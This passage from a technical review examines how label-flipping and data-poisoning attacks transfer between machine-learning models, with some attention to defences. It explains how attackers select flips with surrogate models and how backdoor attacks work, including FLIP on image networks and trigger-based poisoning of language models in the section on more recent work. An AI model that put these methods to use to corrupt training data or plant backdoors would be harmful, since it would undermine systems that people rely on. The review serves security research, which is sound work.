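|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| SVM | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LS-SVM | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Adding a mislabelled copy of a training point has almost the same effect as flipping its label if logistic regression or an SVM classifies the point with confidence. The two attacks become less alike once the attacker moves the copies, because the copies can end up where there are no real data.

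### Three quantities

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) traces transfer to three quantities, and a short calculation gives two of them. Suppose the attacker has inserted one point and can move it by a small distance ε to raise the victim's loss on correctly labelled validation data. Let G_V be the gradient of that loss with respect to the inserted point's inputs, taking retraining into account, and let G_S be the same gradient for the surrogate. A small move δ raises the victim's loss by about δᵀG_V.

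An attacker who knows the victim moves the point along G_V, which raises the loss by ε‖G_V‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves it along G_S instead, so δ = εG_S/‖G_S‖, and the victim's loss rises by

ε · G_SᵀG_V / ‖G_S‖ = ε · ‖G_V‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Dividing this by the matched attack's ε‖G_V‖ leaves cos θ, which is the share of the damage that the transferred attack keeps. If the gradients are 60° apart, it keeps half, and if they are at right angles it keeps nothing.

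The size of the victim's gradient, ‖G_V‖, limits how much a small move can increase the victim's loss, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, measures how much less effective the attack is because the attacker uses the surrogate instead of the victim. Their third quantity is the variance of the loss at the attack point across surrogates trained on different samples of similar data. If this variance is high, the attacker may move the point towards a peak in the loss that exists only for the surrogate's own training set.

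The cosine describes only the damage added by moving the point. The victim's loss before the move already includes the harm from the false label, which is the part that resembles a label flip. So a high cosine doesn't show that flipping the same labels would do the most damage to both models.

The size of the gradient can also mislead, because it measures loss rather than errors. Under very strong regularisation, cutting C to a tenth cuts every score and the gradient to a tenth, but the predicted labels stay the same, whether or not the training data is poisoned. Demontis and colleagues advise comparing gradient sizes only between models trained with the same algorithm, but when regularisation is this strong, even that comparison exaggerates its benefit.

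### Tests on digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They used 500 training images, 1,000 validation images for computing the attack and 1,000 test images, and averaged their results over ten random splits. The attacker could add up to 125 points, or 20% of the enlarged training set. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of surrogate.

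| Surrogate | Strong regularisation | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 0.01 | C = 100 |
| Logistic regression | C = 0.01 | C = 10 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 100 | α = 10 |
| RBF-kernel SVM | C = 1 | C = 100 |

The ridge classifier minimises the squared loss plus a penalty with weight α, so it is essentially a linear LS-SVM. The test therefore covers all three linear models that Zhao and colleagues attacked. The victim models were these eight plus random forests and several neural networks. A second test used photographs of six people, with 300 for training, and the models had to tell the most photographed person from the other five.

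On the digits, matched attacks did significantly more harm to the weakly regularised version of each victim model than to the strongly regularised one. The same was true on the faces, except for logistic regression, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

Attacks usually transferred best when the surrogate was regularised about as strongly as the victim. The exceptions were attacks made with strongly regularised logistic regression and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear victims generally. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise an attacker to find out how strongly the victim is regularised and to match it. Zhao and colleagues recommended a linear surrogate but didn't report the regularisation parameter C for their transfer experiments, so some of the differences they found between types of model may be due to differences in regularisation.

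The best surrogate is different in test-time attacks. When Demontis and colleagues altered test digits by a medium amount to fool a strongly regularised linear SVM, twelve victim models misclassified 64% or 69% of them on average, depending on how much data the surrogate had. They misclassified only 41% or 22% of the digits altered to fool the weakly regularised SVM. Surrogates with a stable loss have an advantage in test-time attacks. In poisoning, most models have a fairly stable loss anyway, and alignment matters more. Among SVM surrogates, those with the more variable loss even transferred better on the digits, the opposite of what the third quantity would predict.

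Alignment did track transfer in the poisoning tests. It correlated with how similarly the attacker moved the points for the two models, and with the victim's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under the matched one. That ratio can overstate how much of the damage transfers, because both errors include the mistakes the victim makes on clean data. If a victim's error is 10% on clean data and 20% after the matched attack, a transferred attack that did nothing would still give a ratio of 50%. For a victim that resists every attack, the ratio is close to 100%, the same as for perfect transfer.

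An attacker also can't calculate the alignment without knowing the victim model, as Demontis and colleagues acknowledge. The alignment therefore explains why an attack transferred, but an attacker without that knowledge has to choose a surrogate using a rough guide, such as the likely strength of regularisation.

In some cases the transferred attack did more damage than the matched one. The first-order argument can't explain this, because a cosine is never above 1. Demontis and colleagues' explanation is that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker's search to points that harm the victim more than those found by attacking the victim directly. The same probably happened with some of Zhao and colleagues' flips.

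Random forests resisted the inserted points, and so did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Like the flexible models discussed earlier, these victims can probably fit a few outlying points without changing their predictions much elsewhere.

Digits altered to attack weakly regularised models looked almost unchanged, while those altered to attack strongly regularised models were visibly distorted. If the digits were mislabelled to begin with, as in Muñoz-González and colleagues' experiments, the attacks on weakly regularised models were close to plain label flipping. The attacks on strongly regularised models depended more on changes to the images, which a label flipper cannot make. The results for weakly regularised surrogates are therefore probably the better guide to label flips, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments flipped labels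 alone.

### The results on faces

In the face tests, Demontis and colleagues found no significant difference in average transfer between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates for any of the four types (p = 0.75 for linear SVMs, 0.21 for logistic regression, 0.75 for ridge and 0.11 for RBF-kernel SVMs). They suggest that the training sets were too small, but still say that the face tests confirm their main findings.

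The test was also weak. It counts the splits in which one version of the surrogate does better than the other. With ten splits and no ties, one version has to do better in at least nine for the p-value to fall below 0.05, and eight gives 0.11. The splits also overlapped because they all came from the same 1,288 photographs, so they provided less evidence than ten separate datasets would.

This comparison also doesn't test the advice to match the surrogate's regularisation to the victim's. Strongly and weakly regularised surrogates could do equally well on average over all victims even if matching matters a great deal, because each kind might do better against victims regularised like itself. Testing the advice would require comparing matching pairs with non-matching pairs, and the published p-values don't come from that comparison.

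### Transfer between linear models and a small neural network

Muñoz-González and colleagues had run a simpler transfer experiment in 2017, the same year as Zhao and colleagues' paper, and also believed they were the first to study transfer for poisoning. They compared logistic regression, Adaline (an early linear classifier that minimises squared loss) and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units. One dataset was Spambase, reduced to 54 features that record whether a word is present. The other contained 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, and 549 harmless programs, each described by 400 features.

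Muñoz-González and colleagues trained each model on 100 examples, let the attacker add up to 20 more, and averaged the results over ten splits. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the whole training set, and only the type of model was unknown. Muñoz-González's team measured errors on separate test data, so memorised training labels could not distort the results.

On Spambase, matched attacks raised the error of both linear models to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, and the network's error to as much as 25%. Points computed for either linear model did about as much harm to the other, and less but still noticeable harm to the network. Points computed for the network did much less harm to the linear models.

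Zhao and colleagues found the same asymmetry for flips computed with RBF-kernel SVMs. A poor search probably doesn't explain it, because the points computed for the network did harm the network. On the ransomware data, the network seemed just as vulnerable to matched attacks as the linear models. So both kinds of poisoning provide some evidence that an attack that harms a flexible model won't necessarily harm a linear one.

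But the training sets were tiny. With 100 programs and 400 features, a linear model can probably fit every label, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on neural networks, found that an attack's success can depend strongly on training set size even when the poisoned share stays the same. Results from 100, 300 or 500 training points may therefore not hold for a mail provider with millions of messages.

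### What else the attacker may not know

Not knowing the type of model may be a minor handicap for an attacker. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers by four things they may lack: knowledge of the features, of the algorithm and of the training instances, and the ability to change particular features (leverage).

They tested an integrity attack called StingRay, which is almost the reverse of label flipping, since the attacker controls inputs but not labels. To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, the attacker takes similar harmless apps and adds some of the malicious app's features to them. These modified apps enter the training set labelled as harmless, and the detector learns to associate the added features with harmless apps.

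The victim was a linear SVM with 545,333 features, trained on 85,148 apps. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks, each with at most 425 poison apps. The table shows how often the victim classified the malicious app as benign across all attacks, including those that had failed on the surrogate.

| What the attacker lacked | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The algorithm (surrogate: a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent) | 42% |
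| The SVM's settings | 48% |
| 90% of the training apps | 27% |
| All training apps (about half as many similar apps instead) | 39% |
| All training apps (a tenth as many similar apps instead) | 24% |
| Knowledge of 40% of the features | 13% |
| Knowledge of 80% of the features | 5% |
| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% |

This attacker lost 8 percentage points from using the wrong algorithm and up to 45 from missing features. But the algorithm test was easy, because both models were linear and the surrogate may even have been an SVM trained by a different procedure. Suciu and colleagues don't say which loss it used. The attacker lost only two points from using the wrong SVM settings, which suggests that a mismatch in regularisation isn't always serious.

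The surrogate's results were also misleading. With only 20% of the features, the attack appeared to work 79% of the time on the surrogate, but those apparently successful attacks worked on the real detector in only 3% of cases.

Limits on the attacker mattered far less on a neural network that classifies small colour photographs. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with full knowledge and between 67% and 79% of the time in the other conditions. Suciu and colleagues pointed out that attackers who could change only part of each image sometimes did better than unrestricted ones, but with just 100 target images per condition, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

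These results suggest a gap in the research on label flips, because Zhao and colleagues and Vasu and colleagues hid only the type of model from the attacker. A spammer can read the messages they mislabel, but may not know which features the filter extracts or what other users have sent. If features matter as much for label flips as they did for StingRay, the published transfer results could greatly overstate what an attacker without this knowledge can achieve.

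### More recent work

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists poisoning that works across different models as a task for future research. The experiment in *Pick Your Poison* (September 2026) is closer to label flipping in one respect, because the attacker chooses which examples in a larger pool to poison. The attacker wants a language model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a trigger. The experimenters chose ten sets of examples that worked well on one model, LLaMA-3-8B, and used them unchanged on nine other models.

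Transfer depended on the behaviour the attacker wanted. Many of the chosen sets beat the average random set when the attacker wanted the model to refuse requests or comply with them, but results were more mixed when the attacker wanted it to issue a particular command. The best chosen set beat the best of ten random sets for all three behaviours.

*Pick Your Poison* also measures how consistently some poisoning sets are more harmful than others across models. It poisoned 11 models with the same ten random sets, ranked the sets by their effect on each model, and correlated the rankings. This requires no gradients, so it would work for any pair of models, including decision trees. With only ten sets, though, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

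### An alignment measure for label flips

One could build a similar measure for label flips from the first-order effect of a flip. The formula in the previous section gives each training label a score, C · cᵢ · yᵢxᵢᵀv, which estimates how much flipping that label would raise the attacker's objective. The surrogate and the victim each produce a list of n scores, and the obvious measure is the cosine between the two lists.

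But the cosine is the right measure only when the attacker can move a point by a fixed distance in any direction. A label flipper picks whole labels up to a budget B. The corresponding first-order share is

share kept = (victim's scores added up over the surrogate's top B flips) / (victim's scores added up over its own top B flips)

Suppose the surrogate gives five labels the scores 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the victim gives them 5, 1, 4, 1 and 0, and the budget is two flips. By the victim's scores, the surrogate's top two flips are worth 5 + 1 = 6 to the attacker, and the victim's own top two are worth 5 + 4 = 9. The share kept is therefore 67%, while the cosine is 0.90. The share can also be higher than the cosine. In the earlier example with three training points, the scores are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 for the SVM and 3 : 1 : 1 for logistic regression, which gives a cosine of 0.95. With a budget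 of one flip, the share is 100% because the same point has the highest score in both models.

The scores are easy to calculate if the attacker's objective is the victim's loss on the true training labels. For logistic regression and the LS-SVM, training on clean labels stops where C times the gradient of that loss equals −w₀. Substituting this into the formula gives each label the score

cᵢ · yᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹w₀

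When H is close to the identity matrix, these scores rank the labels by margin, which is the furthest-first rule again.

With weak regularisation these scores are a poor guide, because w₀ nearly minimises the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The slope at w₀ is close to zero, so most of the damage from a large set of flips comes from higher-order terms, which these first-order scores leave out. PGA has a similar problem when it starts from clean labels. One could flip some of the labels first and then recompute the scores.

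The ranking method from *Pick Your Poison* avoids this approximation. PGA's 50 runs could supply up to 50 different sets of harmful flips to rank. Random flips would work poorly because they often do so little harm that the rankings would mostly reflect noise. One would train the surrogate and the victim with each set of flips and correlate the damage to the two models. A high correlation would mean that an attacker who keeps the run that most damages the surrogate is also likely to do substantial damage to the victim.

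Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Vasu and colleagues report either measure, and Demontis and colleagues calculated alignment only for inserted points. Someone else may have calculated it for label flips. Doing so for the three linear models would take little computing, and one could compare the predicted shares with the 69% to 102% estimated from Zhao and colleagues' results for SVMs and logistic regression.

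## Does transfer reach trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks?

The first-order scores for label flips only work for models whose weights shift smoothly when a label changes. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights, and a decision tree changes abruptly. For these models, the harm from a set of flips depends mostly on where the flipped points lie relative to one another.

### Scattered and concentrated flips

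In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, a false label can affect only new points that have the mislabelled point among their k nearest neighbours, and it changes a prediction only when false labels form a majority of those neighbours. In a linear model, every flip affects the one boundary that decides all the predictions, so two flips among six points could make all three linear models wrong about all six.

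The calculation below, which is not from any of the papers, shows how much the arrangement of flipped labels matters for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose an attacker flips 30% of the labels in a two-class problem. Assume that on clean data all k neighbours of a new point have the right label, and that every training point serves as a neighbour equally often. If the flips are random, the error rate is the probability that more than half of a new point's k neighbours have false labels. If the attacker instead flips every label in regions that hold 30% of the data, the classifier gets nearly all new points in those regions wrong, for any k. No arrangement can raise the error rate above 0.6k/(k + 1), because each error needs at least (k + 1)/2 false labels among the neighbours.

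| Neighbours k | Error, random flips | Error, whole regions flipped | Upper limit for any flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 57% |

Flips chosen for a linear model probably resemble the flipped regions. In Zhao and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration, PGA's flips formed two clusters of extreme points, and the furthest-first rule also picks points that tend to lie together. If the resemblance holds, then with 21 neighbours, flips transferred from a linear model would do about ten times as much harm as random flips and a little over half as much as the upper limit. This prediction is for new data, so it can't be tested against the published nearest-neighbour results, which appear to come from classifiers scored on their own training points.

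Decision trees are local in a similar way. A tree repeatedly splits the data on one feature and predicts the majority label in each final box. A common rule is to pick the split that maximises 2·w_L·w_R·(p_L − p_R)², where w_L and w_R are the shares of points on the two sides and p_L and p_R are the shares of positive labels there. If a share ρ of labels flips at random, p_L − p_R shrinks on average by the factor 1 − 2ρ for every split, so the ranking of the splits stays about the same, at least while the boxes hold many points. Deeper in the tree, splits create small boxes around individual false labels.

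A random forest mostly averages these small boxes away. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out more than a third of the points, and the boxes fall in different places in different trees. But if an attacker flips most of the labels in one region, nearly every tree will learn the wrong label there, and averaging won't correct it.

Boosted trees may be less local. On the EMBER malware data, flipping 10% of the labels to harm logistic regression raised LightGBM's error by almost 27 percentage points. If each leaf took a majority vote and the flips did not change the splits, the error could have risen by at most about 20 points. LightGBM instead adds up the scores of its trees, so a false label can influence predictions outside its own leaf. The EMBER result is the best published evidence that flips chosen with a linear surrogate transfer to a tree-based model, although the attacker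 had also used LightGBM to preselect the candidates.

### Random flips on digits and clothing

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested its models on new images, which avoids the problem of memorised training labels. It used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing pictures in the same format, taking 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. The experimenters gave randomly chosen training images a wrong label, each picked at random from the nine available. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

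| Dataset | Model | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
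| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

These figures show that both linear models are vulnerable to careless labelling and that the forest largely is not. They don't measure whether an optimised attack transfers, because the flips were not computed to attack any particular model. For the three measures of transfer, the experiment provides A₀ and A_R but not A_T or A_M.

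The test was also easy for the forest. With ten classes, flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves about 80% of the images of each digit correctly labelled and gives each of the nine wrong labels only about 2%, so false labels will rarely outvote true ones in any part of the data. With two classes, all the flipped examples in a class would get the same wrong label, and an attacker could also concentrate them in one part of the data.

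Small differences in the table mean little, because the experiments used only one random seed. The forest's loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped amounts to four test images, and the SVM did slightly better on that dataset at 20% than at 10%. The results also don't show which linear model is more fragile, because logistic regression lost more on MNIST and the SVM lost more on Fashion-MNIST. The SVM was already about six points behind on clean data. The paper doesn't report C, the regularisation parameter, so a poor choice of C could explain some of the SVM's losses.

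The same paper shows that a forest can resist scattered false labels and still be easy to poison. In a separate test, the experimenters stamped a small white square on 5% to 20% of the training images and labelled them all class 0. The forests then assigned at least 99% of other images with the square to class 0, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. A label flipper can't change the images, but the result fits the argument about concentration. The stamped images share a feature that few clean images have, so a tree can isolate them in a box where nearly all the labels agree.

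### How a neural network responds to flips in one class

A baseline experiment in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* gives a rough picture of local damage in a neural network. The experimenters relabelled randomly chosen images of trucks as deer in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. They then trained a ResNet-32 on the altered data and measured its accuracy on all ten classes.

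Relabelling all 5,000 trucks, which flipped a tenth of all the labels, left no training image with the label "truck", so the network must have got practically every truck wrong. Its overall accuracy was still 83.0%, which means it got about 92% of the images in the other nine classes right. A network trained on clean labels scored 92.4% overall, so the attack barely affected those nine classes.

If accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 92% throughout, we can also estimate from the overall accuracies how many trucks the network classified correctly at smaller budgets.

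| Share of trucks relabelled | Overall accuracy | Implied accuracy on trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 94% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 87% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 80% |
| 30% | 90.0% | 71% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 47% |
| 100% | 83.0% | 0% |

The network's accuracy on trucks fell steadily as the share of false labels rose, more like that of a nearest-neighbour classifier with very few neighbours. This makes sense for a network trained until it fits almost every label. A majority vote among many similar images would have classified nearly all the trucks correctly until close to half the labels were false. Neural networks can therefore contain the damage from flips, but a forest would probably resist it better.

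### Transfer between network architectures

If the attacker wants a backdoor, it matters a lot which labels are flipped. With 1,500 trucks relabelled at random, the network classified 23% of trucks with the trigger pattern as deer. With 1,500 flips chosen by FLIP, the network classified 99.8% of them as deer, and its overall accuracy was almost the same (89.9%).

FLIP works in three steps:

1. The attacker trains surrogate networks on images that contain the trigger and have the target label, and records how the weights change.
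2. The attacker adjusts the labels of the unaltered images until a training step on them changes the weights in a similar way.
3. The attacker finds the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and flips those.

The flips end up concentrated in one class, although the method doesn't force this. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 flipped images, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". For a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat".

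*Label Poisoning is All You Need* compares matched and transferred flips for three architectures. ResNet-18 is a larger relative of ResNet-32, and VGG-19 is an older design without the shortcut connections that define ResNets. The table shows the percentage of triggered trucks that the victim model classified as deer.

| Victim | Surrogate in the transferred attack | 500 flips: matched | 500 flips: transferred | 1,500 flips: matched | 1,500 flips: transferred |
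|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 87.2 | 74.5 | 99.8 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 82.4 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-32 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 69.5 | 63.0 |

Clean models made this mistake at most 0.3% of the time, so the ratio of the two success rates is close to the share of damage kept. With 1,500 flips, the transferred attacks kept 95% of the damage on ResNet-32, 119% on ResNet-18 and 91% on VGG-19. The 119% probably means that FLIP searched poorly with ResNet-18 as its surrogate, as PGA did with some models.

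The VGG-19 result is the most informative because it tests transfer between architecture families. VGG-19 was harder to backdoor than the ResNets, but using a surrogate with a different architecture from the victim's reduced the attack's success only slightly. Flips computed on a ResNet-32 also succeeded 99.7% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained with Adam, a different optimiser from the attacker's.

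All of these victim models are convolutional image networks, and each comparison uses only one combined set of labels per surrogate. The reported standard errors include variation from retraining the victim, but not from repeating the search for flips. The attack tries to preserve overall accuracy, so these results provide no evidence about availability attacks. In 2026, Dey and Islam reproduced the 99.7% success of FLIP's flips, but they used the same architecture for surrogate and victim.

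*Pick Your Poison* tested transfer between language models, using backdoors made by inserting examples rather than flipping labels. Poisoning sets chosen on one model beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two behaviours, and on four of nine for a third.

### Is a network's last layer a logistic regression?

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* gives a reason to expect that flips that harm logistic regression will also harm neural networks. A typical classification network ends in a linear layer that turns its internal features into class scores. If those features stay fixed, training the last layer is the same as training a logistic regression on them.

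In each training round, the study's attacker receives a share k of the training batch and may flip a share b of those labels. (Here k no longer counts neighbours.) The attacker sees the current model and wants the update to point away from the one that clean labels would produce. In a logistic regression with several classes, the clean gradient has one vector Δ_c for each class c. Changing an image's label from y to c reduces the alignment between the poisoned and clean gradients in proportion to

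(Δ_c − Δ_y)ᵀx

The attacker computes this number for every available image and every wrong label, then makes the flips with the largest positive values. The paper proves that, if the server averages the participants' updates, no other choice within the budget reduces the alignment more in that round.

The experiments tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using logistic regression and a two-layer network, and averaged the results over six runs. As with logistic regression, optimised flips generally lowered the network's accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The paper shows the accuracies only as graphs. For the same total number of flips, the attacker often did more damage with access to many labels, flipping a few of them, than with access to a few labels, flipping most of them, because wider access gives the attacker a larger choice of harmful flips.

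The paper leaves open whether the rule is still the best choice for other classifiers. For a single training step, a short derivation shows that an extended version of it is. For any network with class scores z_c(x) trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, changing a label from y to c reduces the alignment in proportion to

Δᵀ(∇z_c(x) − ∇z_y(x))

where Δ is now the clean gradient for all the weights and ∇z_c(x) shows how the score for class c responds to each of them. The effects of separate flips still add up, so taking the largest values is still optimal. Looking only at the last layer leaves out the part of the gradient that changes the features.

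Over a whole training run, the argument is much weaker, because the features adapt to the false labels. Dey and Islam measured this with a ResNet-32 trained once on clean labels and once on labels that contained FLIP's dog-to-cat flips. They took the features that feed the last layer and scored each training image by the share of its nearest neighbours that had a different label. A flipped image scored higher than an unflipped one 99.5% of the time with the features learned from clean labels, but only 54.6% of the time with those learned from the contaminated labels, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the false labels had apparently moved the features of many mislabelled dogs away from those of the other dogs and in among those of the cats.

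A logistic regression on fixed features can't do this. It has to fit the false labels with the features it has, so a minority of mislabelled dogs among correctly labelled ones often won't change its predictions. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested a victim of this kind, a large pretrained vision transformer with only its last layer retrained. With 1,500 flips computed on a small ResNet, the backdoor worked 40% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the victim was a fully trained ResNet-32. The fixed features may explain part of that gap, but the two victims also differ in architecture and pretraining.

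In the test on the two-layer network, the attacker chooses new flips in every round, which avoids the problem of changing features. The test therefore transfers the rule for choosing flips from logistic regression to the network, rather than a fixed set of flips. A spammer who mislabels messages before the provider starts training can't adjust the flips in this way. Neither paper ran a direct test of transfer, which would compute one set of flips for a logistic regression, train a network on the flipped data and compare the damage with that from random flips.

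### Flips computed by label propagation

Researchers have run this kind of test on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations. Typically only some of the items have labels, and the network predicts the other labels from each item's features and its neighbours in the graph.

*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, by Liu, Huang and Yi, uses a much simpler surrogate called label propagation. Known labels spread to similar or linked items until each unlabelled item has a weighted average of the labels around it. This method has no weights to train, and its predictions are a linear function of the known labels, as in the LS-SVM. The attacker can therefore calculate how much each known label contributes to a measure of error (its gradient), change the labels with the largest gradients to the most common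 class, and repeat. Two rounds were enough. The victim network then trains on the resulting labels.

Liu and colleagues report that these flips harmed a graph convolutional network about as much as LafAK, an earlier attack that targets an approximation of the network itself. They also report that the attack transferred to two other designs, GAT and GraphSAGE. It worked even when the attacker didn't know the links and measured similarity only from the items' features. The surrogate is then close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the result suggests that flips can transfer from local models to neural networks.

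Attacks should transfer here because some graph networks are mathematically equivalent to label propagation followed by ordinary training, which effectively makes the surrogate one component of the victim. Differences between the victims also fit the contrast between local and global damage. The model with its non-linear steps removed was more vulnerable than the others, while the most robust, APPNP, averages over a large neighbourhood, which should reduce the effect of isolated false labels.

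Two features of the method make the results harder to interpret. First, the attack relabels every flipped item as the most common class, while the random baseline spreads its false labels over several classes, so part of the attack's advantage may come from concentrating the labels rather than from choosing the items. Second, if the attacker uses the same form of propagation to predict the missing labels and to measure the error, and doesn't round the predictions, the error and all its gradients start at zero. The first round of flips is then arbitrary, much like PGA's random start.

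Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski later questioned the field's evaluations in *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They found that the best attacks were no better than random flips in some settings, and that correcting flaws in the evaluations changed results by up to 19.37% on Cora-ML, one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used. Their *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2023) claims that their own attacks, devised for one model, harm many others. The 2024 version of that paper adds two attacks up to about 8% stronger than the previous best. These findings make Liu and colleagues' claim of transfer less certain, but they don't suggest that graph networks are safe from flips computed on another model.

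## Does hiding the model protect it, and which defences hold for any attack?

Keeping a model secret does little to protect it if label flips computed for a different model do almost as much harm. By the earlier estimates from Zhao and colleagues' results, attackers who confused a linear SVM with logistic regression still did 69% to 102% of the damage they would have done with flips computed for the right model. Linear models withstood flips computed for an RBF-kernel SVM, but an attacker can avoid that problem by choosing a linear surrogate.

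Security researchers also distrust this kind of secrecy on principle. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm perfectly, which leaves security by design as the only workable defence. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) calls reliance on secrecy poor practice.

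The transfer experiments on SVMs and logistic regression didn't test whether hiding the training data helps, because their attackers had the whole training set with its true labels. The closest evidence comes from other attacks. In Suciu and colleagues' tests on Android malware, hiding 90% of the training apps lowered the attack's success about three times as much as hiding the algorithm. FLIP, the label attack on image networks, also depended more on the attacker's knowledge of the data than of the architecture.

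A label flipper may need less data than these attackers did. The furthest-first rule requires only a rough idea of the clean model's direction, so a spammer could train their own filter on public email, then mislabel the messages in their own accounts that this filter classifies most confidently. None of the transfer experiments tested this. The spammer can't flip other users' labels, so limiting how many labels each account contributes would probably protect a filter better than hiding the model.

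### Can a provider find the flipped labels?

Zhao and colleagues announce in their abstract a defence algorithm that identifies the points most likely to be attacked. The paper contains no such algorithm and only discusses two possible directions, which are looking for patterns among flipped points and modelling the attacker and provider as players in a game. They point out that PGA flipped mostly extreme points, in two clusters, and suggest that a provider who finds one flipped label should check the points next to it.

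This pattern comes from 100 artificial points with two features, and it is probably much less useful when there are more features. The provider can measure a point's distance from the centre of the data without trusting any labels, but a flip's harm to a linear model depends mainly on the distance along one direction. If the k features are uncorrelated and normally distributed with equal variance, the correlation between the squares of these two distances is 1/√k. That is 0.71 for two features but only 0.13 for the 57 features of Spambase. Distance from the model's boundary would indicate harm better, but the provider has only the contaminated model, whose boundary the attack has already moved.

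As Goldblum and colleagues note, label flips leave no strange-looking inputs, so the only trace is a label that doesn't fit its input.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, look for labels that don't fit by comparing each training point's label with those of its k nearest neighbours. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label is at least a threshold η, their defence gives the point that label. Otherwise the point keeps its own.

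They tested the relabelling defence on a linear classifier with the hinge loss, using 100 training points from each of three datasets. Their attack flips one label at a time, each time choosing the flip that most raises the error on separate validation data. Making 20 flips this way takes 1,810 training runs. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 on Spambase and 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. Relabelling brought the error back to about the clean level on the first two datasets and slightly above it on the digits. When no labels had been flipped, relabelling raised the error a little.

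Paudice and colleagues used 100 clean validation points to choose k. Zhao and colleagues object to defences that need clean data, because such data can be expensive or may itself be contaminated.

The threshold of 0.5 used in the main experiments causes a more basic weakness. With two classes, the more common label among the neighbours always meets that threshold, so the defence replaces every label with its neighbours' majority vote. The linear model then trains on the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, including its mistakes. By the earlier calculation, with 30% of labels flipped at random and 21 neighbours, only 3% of labels would still be false after relabelling. All 30% would stay false if the attacker flipped whole regions instead.

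Relabelling can even add false labels. Suppose the attacker uses the same 30% budget to flip 60% of the labels in regions that hold half the data. With 21 neighbours, a point inside these regions has an 83% chance of getting the false label, so the defence would raise the share of false labels from 30% to about 41%, ignoring points near the regions' edges. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated flips call for more advanced techniques, which they leave to future work.

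An attacker who knows the defence could also target the vote directly. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives a label-flipping attack with provable guarantees against nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Bal and colleagues measured how badly relabelling can fail. They used IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced RoBERTa, a language model. The table shows final test accuracy in per cent. The SVMs have an RBF kernel and use features taken from RoBERTa, and FLORAL is Bal and colleagues' own defence. (They abbreviate label sanitisation as "LS-SVM", which has nothing to do with the least-squares SVM.)

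| Labels flipped | RoBERTa | SVM, no defence | SVM, relabelling | SVM, FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 25% | 86.1 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 87.9 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 77.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

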